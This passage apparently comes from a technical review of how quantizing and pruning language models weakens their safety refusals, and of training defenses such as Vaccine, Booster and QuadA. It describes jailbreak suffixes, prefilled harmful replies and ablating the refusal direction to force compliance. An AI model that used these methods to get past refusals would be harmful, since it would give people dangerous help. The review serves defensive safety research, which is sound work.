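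The 1.7B model's jump of 21 points is harder to interpret. The researchers marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Under INT4, 349 of the 450 replies counted as compliant, but only 261 were coherent. The share of replies that were both compliant and coherent was therefore between 35.6% and 58.0%, compared with 53.6% to 56.7% at full precision. That share rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen. A repetitive reply can still contain harmful advice before it starts to loop, but much of the jump may come from a broken model, whose score on a coding benchmark fell from 41.46% to 9.15%.

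Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested the same two models in another 4-bit format, NF4, and found no increase in harmful answers. They used 313 prompts from StrongREJECT and counted a reply as harmful if the StrongREJECT grader scored it above 0.5. The share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. It also barely changed for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The difference from *Jagged Robustness* could come from the format, the prompts or the grader.

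### Other models at 4 bits

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on 520 harmful prompts. It used human labels for a small sample to correct the automatic labels for the rest. By this estimate, NF4 raised harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6%. Across the models, the change in non-refusals measured by an automatic refusal detector ranged from a 1.2-point decrease to an 18.5-point increase. At 8 bits, the corrected estimate fell by one point.

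The 95% interval for the 4-bit rise, 1.7 to 3.5 points, depends on how Abbas and colleagues used their human labels. They sorted replies by automatic label and assumed that the share humans would label harmful within each category was the same at both precisions. If that share was 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every category, the rise disappears. Their human-labeled sample was too small to rule this out.

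The quantization method also matters, and no method is best for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested three 4-bit methods on 1,067 difficult safety questions and measured the share of safe replies.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
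| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, preserved the safety of Llama completely but was the worst method for Mistral.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses, in tests of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, changed refusal by at most 2.7 points. But seven of the eleven copies quantized with AWQ or GPTQ lost between 12 and 68 points while their text quality scores held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the loss.

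I would be cautious about the most extreme cases.

The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused 68 points less often than the original, but its text quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, so the two versions may have differed in something else, such as the prompt format or software. Results also conflict for AWQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's copy refused 22.7 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal) only 1.0 point more often, well within sampling error.

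### The effect of a particular rounding error

Kaya's experiments help explain why such results disagree, since plain 4-bit rounding had opposite effects on two models. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful reply, rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%. On jailbreak prompts, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

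Kaya then took the rounding error E, the difference between the rounded and original weights, and built models with weights W + aE for several values of a. Setting a to 1 reproduces the quantized model, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. In both models the effect grew almost linearly with a. Reversing the errors appeared to reverse the effect, although neither reversed model differed significantly from the original. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero.

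The first-order term g·d predicts this. If curvature were responsible, E and −E would have the same effect. As with the panda preference, the model had only partly learned the behavior. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of these jailbreaks at full precision, so the loss presumably still had a slope on them. A defense that only reduces curvature would not remove this effect.

A standard quality check can miss the change in compliance. With only half of the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often, but the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed.

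### Pruning and the refusal direction

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) examined the internals of compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They pruned half of the weights with Wanda or by magnitude, and quantized the models with AWQ or the 8-bit method LLM.int8(). For Wanda, they compared calibration on harmful requests paired with refusals to calibration on everyday instructions from Alpaca.

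They measured ASR on 100 harmful prompts in three settings: plain prompts, prompts with an adversarial suffix (text optimized to prevent refusal), and altered sampling, in which an attacker changes how the model picks words and tries several times. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Model | Plain | Suffix | Altered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 27% |
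| Llama 2, Wanda with refusals | 17% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with Alpaca | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 2, magnitude | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama 3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusals | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with Alpaca | 4% | 13% | 12% |

Wanda barely changed the results for plain prompts but made the models more vulnerable to suffixes, especially with Alpaca as calibration data. Magnitude pruning did much more damage, but the plain and altered-sampling columns come from prompts without the markers that normally surround a user's message. With the markers restored, altered sampling succeeded only 1% of the time against the magnitude-pruned model.

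To find the refusal direction, Chhabra and Khalili subtracted the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They computed this difference at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. Every compressed model still had such a direction. Removing it from the activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

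Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

Their own results raise doubts about that explanation. In both models, calibrating Wanda with refusals moved the direction further than calibrating with Alpaca did, yet left the model safer against suffixes. Some of the apparent shift may also come from the search for the direction, which often picked a different layer or token position after pruning. When it picked the same layer and position in Llama 3, the similarity was 0.90. Kadadekar also found that the direction barely changed in any quantized model tested, with similarities above 0.97 even in those that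 had lost most of their refusals.

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair. In one layer of the pruned model, they replace each weight matrix W that feeds the main activations with

W + α r rᵀW,

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. This amplifies the part of the layer's output that lies along r. It cut the suffix ASR of Llama 2 pruned with Alpaca by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, with little effect on general benchmarks. For the magnitude-pruned model, plain-prompt ASR fell by only a fifth, to about 48%.

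### Can pruning make a model safer?

In an earlier study, *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that light pruning could strengthen refusal. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight models, then tested each model on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak templates. Llama 2 refused more often as pruning increased to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but at 30% it was less safe than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, did not.

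The evidence from other attacks is more limited. On a different set of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, the unpruned Llama 2 refused 5,699, and 20% pruning added seven refusals. Against automatically optimized suffixes, 30% pruning reduced successful attacks from four out of ten to none, but four succeeded at 40% pruning. With only ten prompts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

More recent studies of heavier pruning mostly find that refusal declines. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* examines depth pruning, which removes entire layers. In every model family tested, refusal of unsafe prompts fell, from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% after. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), researchers removed 30% of three larger models while protecting the parts they had linked to refusal. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a standard method using the same amount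 of compute. So the effect on refusal depends on which parts a method removes as well as how much it removes.

### What a fair test of a defense must control

The defended and ordinary models should be equally safe before compression. Otherwise the result can depend on how we measure the loss. In the earlier example, the rate of harmful responses rose from 2% to 12% in the defended model and from 10% to 20% in the ordinary one. Both rates rose by ten points, but the odds of a harmful response grew 6.7-fold in the defended model and 2.3-fold in the ordinary one. Easy prompts can also hide a loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the prompts that Abbas and colleagues used, so a moderate weakening might not show up. A tester can match the two models by adjusting the amount of ordinary safety training, and should include prompts hard enough that both models sometimes fail.

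Safety evaluations of compressed models need a separate category for incoherent replies. Kharinaev and colleagues had human raters label replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or erroneous. When QUIP# reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits, the share of safe replies fell by 11.8 percentage points. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points and erroneous ones for 5.6, so treating all the other categories as unsafe would have nearly doubled the apparent increase in harm.

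The judge can also create a false effect if its error rate changes with compression. Suppose the true harmful share is π, the judge catches a share s of harmful replies, and it correctly clears a share c of harmless ones. With the subscript q for the quantized model, Abbas and colleagues show that the measured change is

(s + c − 1)(π_q − π) + (s_q − s)π_q − (c_q − c)(1 − π_q).

The first term is the true change, shrunk by the judge's errors. The other two terms are nonzero only if those errors differ between the versions. For example, if the true harmful share stays at 10% but the judge wrongly flags 3% of the original model's harmless replies and 10% of the quantized model's, the measured share rises by 6.3 points. In the paper's data, an automatic detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. The paper estimates that only 2.6 points of that drop became harmful compliance, while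 1.1 points were refusals the detector had missed.

A defense that changes how a model refuses can also change the judge's errors. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that, after extra safety training, offers a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal. Phrase matching found no refusals in its replies, and the StrongREJECT grader marked 34.5% of them as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the standard model. They attribute this largely to the style of the replies. Testers should therefore check a sample of replies by hand from the defended and ordinary models, each before and after compression.

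Tests of compressed models should also measure general ability, including whether the model still answers harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks after 4-bit quantization, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so quantization hadn't made it better at recognizing harm. Among the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 4-bit quantization changed the refusal rate on safe prompts by −15.2 to +22.4 points.

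Both models should use the same calibration data, which should not resemble the test prompts. Chhabra and Khalili took their calibration refusals from the same benchmark as their test prompts, which may have made Wanda look safer than it would be on unfamiliar requests. Prompt order can also matter for methods that round activations. When Abbas and colleagues reordered 520 prompts, 35 refusal labels changed for an 8-bit model and one changed at full precision.

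Finally, the test needs enough prompts to compare the safety losses of two models. If compression changes 17% of labels in each model, the difference between their losses has a standard error of about √(0.34/n) for n prompts. With 300 prompts, the 95% margin is ±6.6 points, and reducing it to ±2 points would take about 3,300. But more prompts can't average out the effect of a particular rounding error. Six random errors of the same size as the rounding error changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, only partly because of sampling noise. A fair test would therefore quantize both models in several ways and compare their average losses.

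## Vaccine: training against drift in hidden activations

Among alignment-stage defenses, Vaccine is the one with the most direct reason to work under compression as well. It trains a model to keep giving safe answers while its hidden activations shift, and rounding or deleting weights also shifts them. But Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed it for fine-tuning services, and no published study appears to have quantized or pruned a Vaccine model and measured its refusals, so any prediction about compression has to be based on the mechanism and on tests of similar methods.

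### How harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations

Huang and colleagues ran the same safety data through Llama2-7B before and after fine-tuning. They used "embedding drift" to mean the distance between the two sets of hidden embeddings, the vectors each attention layer outputs. Drift was larger when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. It began to rise at about step 1,000 of fine-tuning, and the loss on the safety data began to rise at about step 1,500.

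The Vaccine paper concludes that drift breaks the refusals, because the shifted vectors may no longer carry the right information about the prompt. The drift and the loss of refusals do occur together, but this is only a correlation. A weight change can't alter a model's answers without altering some activations, so drift would appear even if it were just another effect of the damage rather than the cause of the failed refusals.

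For a single layer with weights W and input x, the output is Wx. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the weights, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, and ΔWx is the drift. The same formula holds for any weight change. With inputs of 1, 1, 10 and 2, rounding the four weights from the earlier example lowers their combined output from 1.59 to 1.40, a drift of −0.19.

### The algorithm

Vaccine looks for weights w that solve

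min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here xᵢ is a harmful prompt, yᵢ is a safe answer to it, and N is the number of such pairs. The shift ε has one vector for each layer, added to that layer's output. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst shift whose combined length over all layers is at most ρ, and training minimizes this loss.

Finding the exact worst shift would take too long, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. To first order, a shift changes the loss by the sum of εₗ·gₗ over the layers, where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output. For a given length, that sum is largest when the shift points along the gradient:

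εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of safety examples through the model and compute gₗ for every layer, leaving the weights alone.
2. Scale these gradients so that their combined length is ρ.
3. Run the same batch again, adding εₗ to the output of each layer.
4. Compute the gradient of this second loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

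In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, ‖g‖ is 5. With ρ = 2, the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the layer that affects the loss more gets the larger shift.

Substituting this shift into the first-order formula gives a worst-case loss of about L + ρ‖g‖. Vaccine therefore behaves roughly like ordinary safety training with an added penalty on how sensitive the loss is to activation shifts. Vaccine applies the shifts only during training, and the developer releases an ordinary weight file.

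The extra pass doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama2-7B, and adds about 0.1 GB to the 38 GB of memory that training already needs.

### Results against harmful fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used LoRA to safety-train Llama2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, replacing some with harmful examples, and measured the harmful score on 500 new prompts.

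| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The gap between the two models peaks at 9.8 points, with 5% harmful data, but they already differed by 6.2 points after fine-tuning on clean data. Compared with clean fine-tuning, 5% harmful data raised the ordinary model's harmful score by 4.0 points and Vaccine's by 0.4, while 20% raised the ordinary model's by 11.4 and Vaccine's by 14.2. So in this experiment Vaccine resisted small amounts of harmful data, and its remaining advantage at 20% came from its lower score after clean fine-tuning. Neither model was very safe to begin with, and the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8% before any fine-tuning.

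Vaccine also lowered the harmful score by 5.6 points for OPT-2.7B and 6.4 points for Vicuna-7B. Across other fine-tuning tasks on Llama2-7B, the reduction ranged from 3.4 points for grade-school math to 13.8 points for general instructions.

With 10% harmful data, the harmful score stayed between 54% and 57% for shift sizes (ρ) up to 1, then fell to 49.0% at ρ = 2 and 44.2% at ρ = 10. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94.4% to 89.0% over the same range.

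The direction of the shifts also matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shifts with random noise of variance 0.005, the harmful score stayed at 56.0% and accuracy fell to 73.8%. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6%, but accuracy on this two-way task fell to 46.6%, no better than guessing, so the model was probably too damaged to give harmful answers.

A variant that uses less compute raises some doubt about how much of the benefit comes from the shifts. It adds them only once every set number of steps and trains normally in between. Adding them every 100 steps gave a harmful score of 51.0%, against 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for ordinary training. Adding them every 10,000 steps still gave 53.2%. With 2,000 examples, batches of five and 50 passes over the data, training takes 20,000 steps, so only two of them included a shift. Two steps seem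 too few to lower the score by 6.0 points from ordinary training. With 500 test prompts, that difference is 1.9 standard errors, so some of it may be chance.

### T-Vaccine: shifting selected layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that shifting only roughly the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 23.75% when they shifted all 32. The gradient of the loss on harmful answers was also much smaller in the last ten layers, which suggested a way to automatically choose which layers to shift.

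Their method, T-Vaccine, computes the length of that gradient at each layer on a set of 200 harmful examples. It divides each length by the total to get that layer's sampling probability, and recalculates the probabilities at regular intervals. At every training step, it uses them to sample a few layers, eight by default, then applies Vaccine's two passes to those layers and freezes the rest. Freezing most layers cuts peak memory use from 34.25 to 23.45 GB, so a 7-billion-weight model fits on a consumer graphics card.

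Liu, Lin and colleagues started from stronger safety training than the original experiment did, and their models were almost equally safe after fine-tuning on clean data. This makes for a fairer comparison of harmful scores:

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
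| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

Here Vaccine clearly slows the loss of safety, and T-Vaccine slows it further, though neither prevents it. The pattern held in Gemma-2-2B, where scores with 10% harmful data were 68.3% for the baseline, 34.1% for Vaccine and 25.6% for T-Vaccine. Qwen2-7B scored below 3% with all three methods, which is too low to compare them.

T-Vaccine's advantage could come from something other than choosing the right layers. If ρ stays the same and the layers have similar gradients, spreading the shift over eight layers instead of 32 doubles each layer's share, from ρ/√32 to ρ/√8. T-Vaccine also freezes the other layers, which changes the training.

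### Why the protection might carry over to compression

Suppose compression changes layer l's weights by Eₗ. The layer's output then drifts by Eₗxₗ, and to first order the loss changes by the sum of gₗ·Eₗxₗ over the layers. That sum is at most ‖g‖ times the combined length of the drift. Vaccine lowers ‖g‖, so it limits the first-order damage from any change to those layers, whether the change comes from harmful data, a quantizer or a pruning method.

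This matters because the first-order term seems to explain how 4-bit rounding changed compliance in Kaya's experiments. Vaccine also suits activation quantization because it computes a new shift for every batch, and activation quantization errors change with every input.

But Vaccine lowers ‖g‖ only for its own training examples, which are plain harmful questions with safe answers, whereas Kaya saw the clearest effects on jailbreaks and on replies with a harmful opening already supplied. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that tolerance carries over only partly to new prompts. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 2 cut the post-fine-tuning loss on the safety data by 85%, but lowered the harmful score on unseen prompts only from 54.4% to 49.0%.

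Vaccine also covers only part of the model. It shifts the outputs of the attention layers, but quantizers round the weights in the MLP blocks too, which process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of the weights in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers.

### How large the shifts are

*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors that several methods for faster inference introduce into activations. Seven methods were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 520 harmful prompts, with the model's weights kept at 16 bits. SmoothQuant and OmniQuant round the activations, and TEAL sets the smallest activations to zero. The other four (Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and NEXUS) replace some of the model's functions with polynomials so that it can run on encrypted data.

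| Method | Typical error per activation entering the MLP | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit activations | 0.027 | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit activations | 0.035 | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| OmniQuant, 8-bit activations | 0.029 | 9.85 | 33.5% |
| OmniQuant, 4-bit activations | 0.036 | 10.79 | 47.1% |
| BumbleBee | 0.026 | 11.28 | 20.6% |
| NEXUS | 0.031 | 12.93 | 21.2% |
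| BOLT | 0.042 | 15.81 | 35.8% |
| Iron | 0.064 | 43.74 | 58.1% |
| TEAL, 25% set to zero | – | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| TEAL, 50% set to zero | – | 8.57 | 57.1% |

BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant produce errors of nearly the same size, but ASR is twice as high with SmoothQuant, so error size alone doesn't determine ASR here either.

Some of these figures need caution. An 8-bit grid is about 17 times finer than a 4-bit one, so its errors should be far smaller, but the reported error sizes differ by a factor of 1.3 at most. The 41.9% ASR is far higher than other studies have found at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues put every prompt into the same generic template instead of each model's own chat format, which may have made refusals unusually fragile and raised the ASR.

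In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in the similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct. W4A16 quantization raised ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 10.7% to 21.0%, and W4A4 raised it to 25.7%. They also added random noise to the model's hidden activations, scaled to each activation's standard deviation. Noise of 8% raised ASR to 20.3%, about as much as W4A16, and noise of 10% matched W4A4.

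Vaccine's shifts are much shorter than errors like these. Llama2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 hidden activations each, or 131,072 per token. If the whole shift of ρ = 2 fell on one token, it would average 2/√131,072, or about 0.0055 per activation. Llama-3.1-8B has the same dimensions, so the reported 8-bit error of 0.027 per activation gives a total length of about 9.8 for one token and 98 for a hundred. Vaccine's limit applies to all layers and tokens together, so it stays at 2 for text of any length. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured errors at a different point in each layer, where activations may be on a different scale.

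However, Vaccine shifts the activations along the gradient, which to first order raises the loss by 2‖g‖. Random errors of 0.027 per activation typically change the loss by only 0.027‖g‖, about 74 times less. Vaccine would therefore prepare the model for much larger loss increases than rounding causes if the loss were linear, but the loss is curved, so low loss within a distance of 2 does not guarantee low loss at a distance of 98.

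### Adding simulated errors to safety training

QuadA, which Zhang and colleagues developed after their measurements, is the closest test of Vaccine's idea for efficiency methods. They first added random noise of increasing size to the activations of ten chat models. ASR rose while perplexity was still fairly low, then fell as the replies turned into gibberish. In Llama-3.1-8B, ASR peaked at 69.2% with noise of 0.075 per activation. Noise in the first few layers (the first four in the Llama models) caused almost all of the damage. This agrees with the T-Vaccine result that the last layers matter least, although the two studies looked at different kinds of damage.

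The noise also scattered the first-layer activations of harmful prompts among those of harmless prompts. Normally, the activations of harmful prompts form a cluster in that layer.

QuadA uses preference training, which makes the safer of two answers more likely relative to the other. During this training, it applies noise to the sensitive early layers, at the size that does the most damage. An extra loss term keeps the first-layer activations of harmful prompts similar to one another. Training makes one pass over about 74,000 examples.

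When Zhang and colleagues added noise at test time, models that had received the same preference training without noise had attack success rates (ASR) of 35.6% to 81.2%. With QuadA, the ASR was at most 1.05%, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 61.8% to 0.2%. Adding noise to every layer during training raised perplexity without making the models any safer.

QuadA also blocked jailbreaks in tests without noise. An attack that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 75.3% of the time before any extra training, 58.4% after plain preference training and 0.2% after QuadA.

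This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse under activation noise, but weaker evidence about compression. Zhang and colleagues tested the hardened models with simulated noise rather than the methods in the table above, and they never rounded the weights. They measured usefulness only by perplexity, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests would still have scored well.

It is also hard to explain why ASR in Llama-3.1-8B was 45.8% instead of 0.2% when the training noise was 10% larger than the most damaging level. If the defense were that sensitive to the noise level, it might fail against real approximations, whose errors vary in size. Yet the QuadA models kept a low ASR over a wide range of noise levels at test time.

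These experiments also do not connect the two kinds of robustness. Zhang and colleagues compared QuadA with plain preference training, but not with Vaccine or any other defense against harmful fine-tuning, and they did not fine-tune the hardened models on harmful data. They found that random noise helped protect against random noise, but in Huang and colleagues' tests it did little against harmful fine-tuning unless it also ruined the model.

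### Random weight changes and real 4-bit models

Liu, Wu and colleagues did test their method on quantized models. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then a few steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the weights. It moves the weights w a short distance β along a random direction v, then the same distance the other way, and uses

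[L(w + βv) − L(w − βv)] / 2β × v

as the gradient. On average, this lowers the loss over a neighborhood of weights instead of at a single point. They concentrated these steps on the layers where noise and quantization raised the loss most.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASR on HarmBench | 16-bit | W4A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After 100 steps of ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
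| After added zeroth-order steps | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training, which cut the safety loss at W4A16 from 10.3 points to 2.3. The zeroth-order steps added little on this measure, but they lowered ASR at W4A4 from 25.0% to 17.7% when a different judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled the replies. The reported percentages suggest a test set of 300 prompts, which would make that difference about 2.2 standard errors.

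Applying Vaccine to an already released chat model gives that model more safety training, which alone could help it stay safe when quantized. A test of Vaccine should therefore compare it with a copy of the same model given the same number of ordinary training steps on the same data.

### What a test of Vaccine would probably find

In such a comparison, a model trained with Vaccine would probably lose slightly less of its refusal behavior at 4 bits than one with ordinary safety training, at least on plain harmful questions like those used in training. The benefit should be smaller on jailbreaks and after heavy pruning, which moved the refusal direction much further than quantization did in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. T-Vaccine may do a little better than Vaccine because it concentrates on earlier layers, where activation errors seem to do the most harm. These are all inferences, and there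 is good reason to expect a small effect or none, because compression causes much larger errors than the shifts Vaccine trains against.

The test would take little work because Huang and colleagues have released their trained models. But the models in the T-Vaccine study would be a better choice, because the ordinary and Vaccine versions had nearly equal harmful scores after clean fine-tuning. Both scores were near 1%, so the test would need harder prompts to detect a moderate loss of safety.

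## Booster: training so that a harmful step gains little

Booster prepares a model for a change to its weights, whereas Vaccine prepares it for shifts in its hidden activations. During safety training, Booster repeatedly simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that it learns little from that step. Booster resists harmful fine-tuning better than Vaccine in most comparisons, but the simulated step is very different from the rounding error from quantization. No published study appears to have quantized or pruned a Booster model and measured its refusals.

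### The regularizer

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, use the term "harmful perturbation" for one step along the gradient of harmful data. Such steps lower the loss on harmful answers, as the earlier experiments on harmful fine-tuning showed, whereas training on a sentiment task alone slightly raised it and barely changed the harmful score. Booster therefore tries to limit how much a harmful step can lower that loss. It minimizes

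f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

Here f is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, like L in the earlier formulas, and h is the loss on harmful answers. A high h means the model assigns low probability to harmful answers. Dividing the gradient ∇h by its length gives a vector of length 1, so α is the length of the simulated step. The bracket is how much h falls after that step, and λ sets the weight of this fall. Huang and colleagues use λ = 5 and α = 0.1 by default.

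Consider two models that fit the safe answers equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on safe answers, f | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss on harmful answers, h | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| h after the simulated step | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Fall in h | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Booster's objective, with λ = 5 | 5.02 | 0.52 |

Booster strongly favors model B, although B initially assigns a higher probability to harmful answers. If each model's harmful loss kept falling by as much as it did in the first step, three steps would bring A's down to 1.0 and B's only to 1.7.

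Something similar happened in the real models. Over 10,000 steps, ordinary safety training raised h from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. If these values are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a token in a harmful answer was about 2% in the ordinary model and 18% in the Booster model. Yet the Booster model's harmful loss fell much more slowly during fine-tuning, and after 2,000 steps it was higher than the ordinary model's.

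### Three passes per step

The exact gradient of the bracket includes second derivatives of h, which are expensive to compute for a large model. Booster leaves them out and updates the weights by

w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))],

where η is the learning rate and w′ stands for the weights after the simulated step. The first pass computes ∇f on a batch of safe answers. The second computes ∇h on a batch of harmful answers. The software then moves the weights to w′, computes the harmful gradient again on the same batch, and returns to w before making the real update.

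Booster makes three passes instead of one, so its safety training took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training and 1.06 for Vaccine. The developer does this training once, before release.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use a first-order expansion to show what this kind of term does. For a small α,

h(w) − h(w′) ≈ α‖∇h(w)‖.

The regularizer therefore penalizes the length of the harmful gradient. In the example, this length is about 10 in model A and about 1 in model B.

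### Results against harmful fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama2-7B much as they had tested Vaccine, with LoRA training and the same mix of sentiment and harmful examples. This time they used 5,000 safe answers for safety training, 5,000 harmful ones for the simulated step and 1,000 test prompts. The comparison includes representation noising, which is meant to destroy the information about harmful answers in the model's activations.

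| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Representation noising | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Booster's average score was 17.3 points lower than Vaccine's and 20.1 points lower than representation noising's, with no loss of accuracy on the sentiment task. The advantage was smaller in other settings. When the user's task was grade-school math, Vaccine did better with 5% harmful data (4.5% against Booster's 7.7%), and Booster did better with 20% (17.3% against Vaccine's 24.6%). With 2,500 fine-tuning examples instead of 1,000, a tenth of them harmful, Booster's score on the sentiment task rose to 50.9%.

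Nguyen and colleagues point out that the original datasets use overlapping examples for safety training, attack and evaluation, so they built three separate sets and repeated the comparison. With 20% harmful data in the sentiment task, Booster still had a lower harmful score than ordinary training (14.3% versus 36.3%), but Vaccine no longer did (44.2%).

An attacker who has the weights can train for longer. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the Booster model on harmful data alone, its harmful score was 1.4% after five passes over the data, 24.3% after 20 and 48.8% after 50. These figures come from a single training run per defense, but they suggest that Booster only delays the loss of refusals.

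### Why rounding falls outside the objective

Booster's regularizer limits the gain from one simulated step of fixed length in one direction. Rounding error has a different direction and is far longer. Its length is about 150 by the earlier estimate for 4-bit rounding, while the simulated step's is 0.1. The two lengths are not strictly comparable, since Booster's step moves only the LoRA weights, and LoRA here scales down their contribution by a factor of eight. But the gap is so wide that a low gain from the simulated step is no evidence of a low gain from rounding.

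Lengthening the simulated step can weaken the defense. In Huang and colleagues' tests, raising the step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score after fine-tuning from 8.3% to 72.4%, compared with 31.8% without a simulated step. They suggest that long steps make training unstable and no longer resemble real fine-tuning.

The regularizer also uses the loss on the harmful training answers, which is the wrong loss for protecting a compressed model. Such a model stops refusing when refusals become less probable, which means that the refusal loss f rises. Booster trains f to be low only at the released weights, as ordinary safety training does. Rounding could therefore raise f sharply while leaving the loss on the harmful answers almost unchanged, and nothing in the objective limits that increase.

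A version designed for compression would apply the simulated change to the safe answers instead. For example, it could penalize f(Q(w)) − f(w), where Q(w) is the rounded model. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar method, which adds simulated quantization noise during safety training. It found that at 3 bits, models showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items where they had previously shown none.

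### Why it might help anyway

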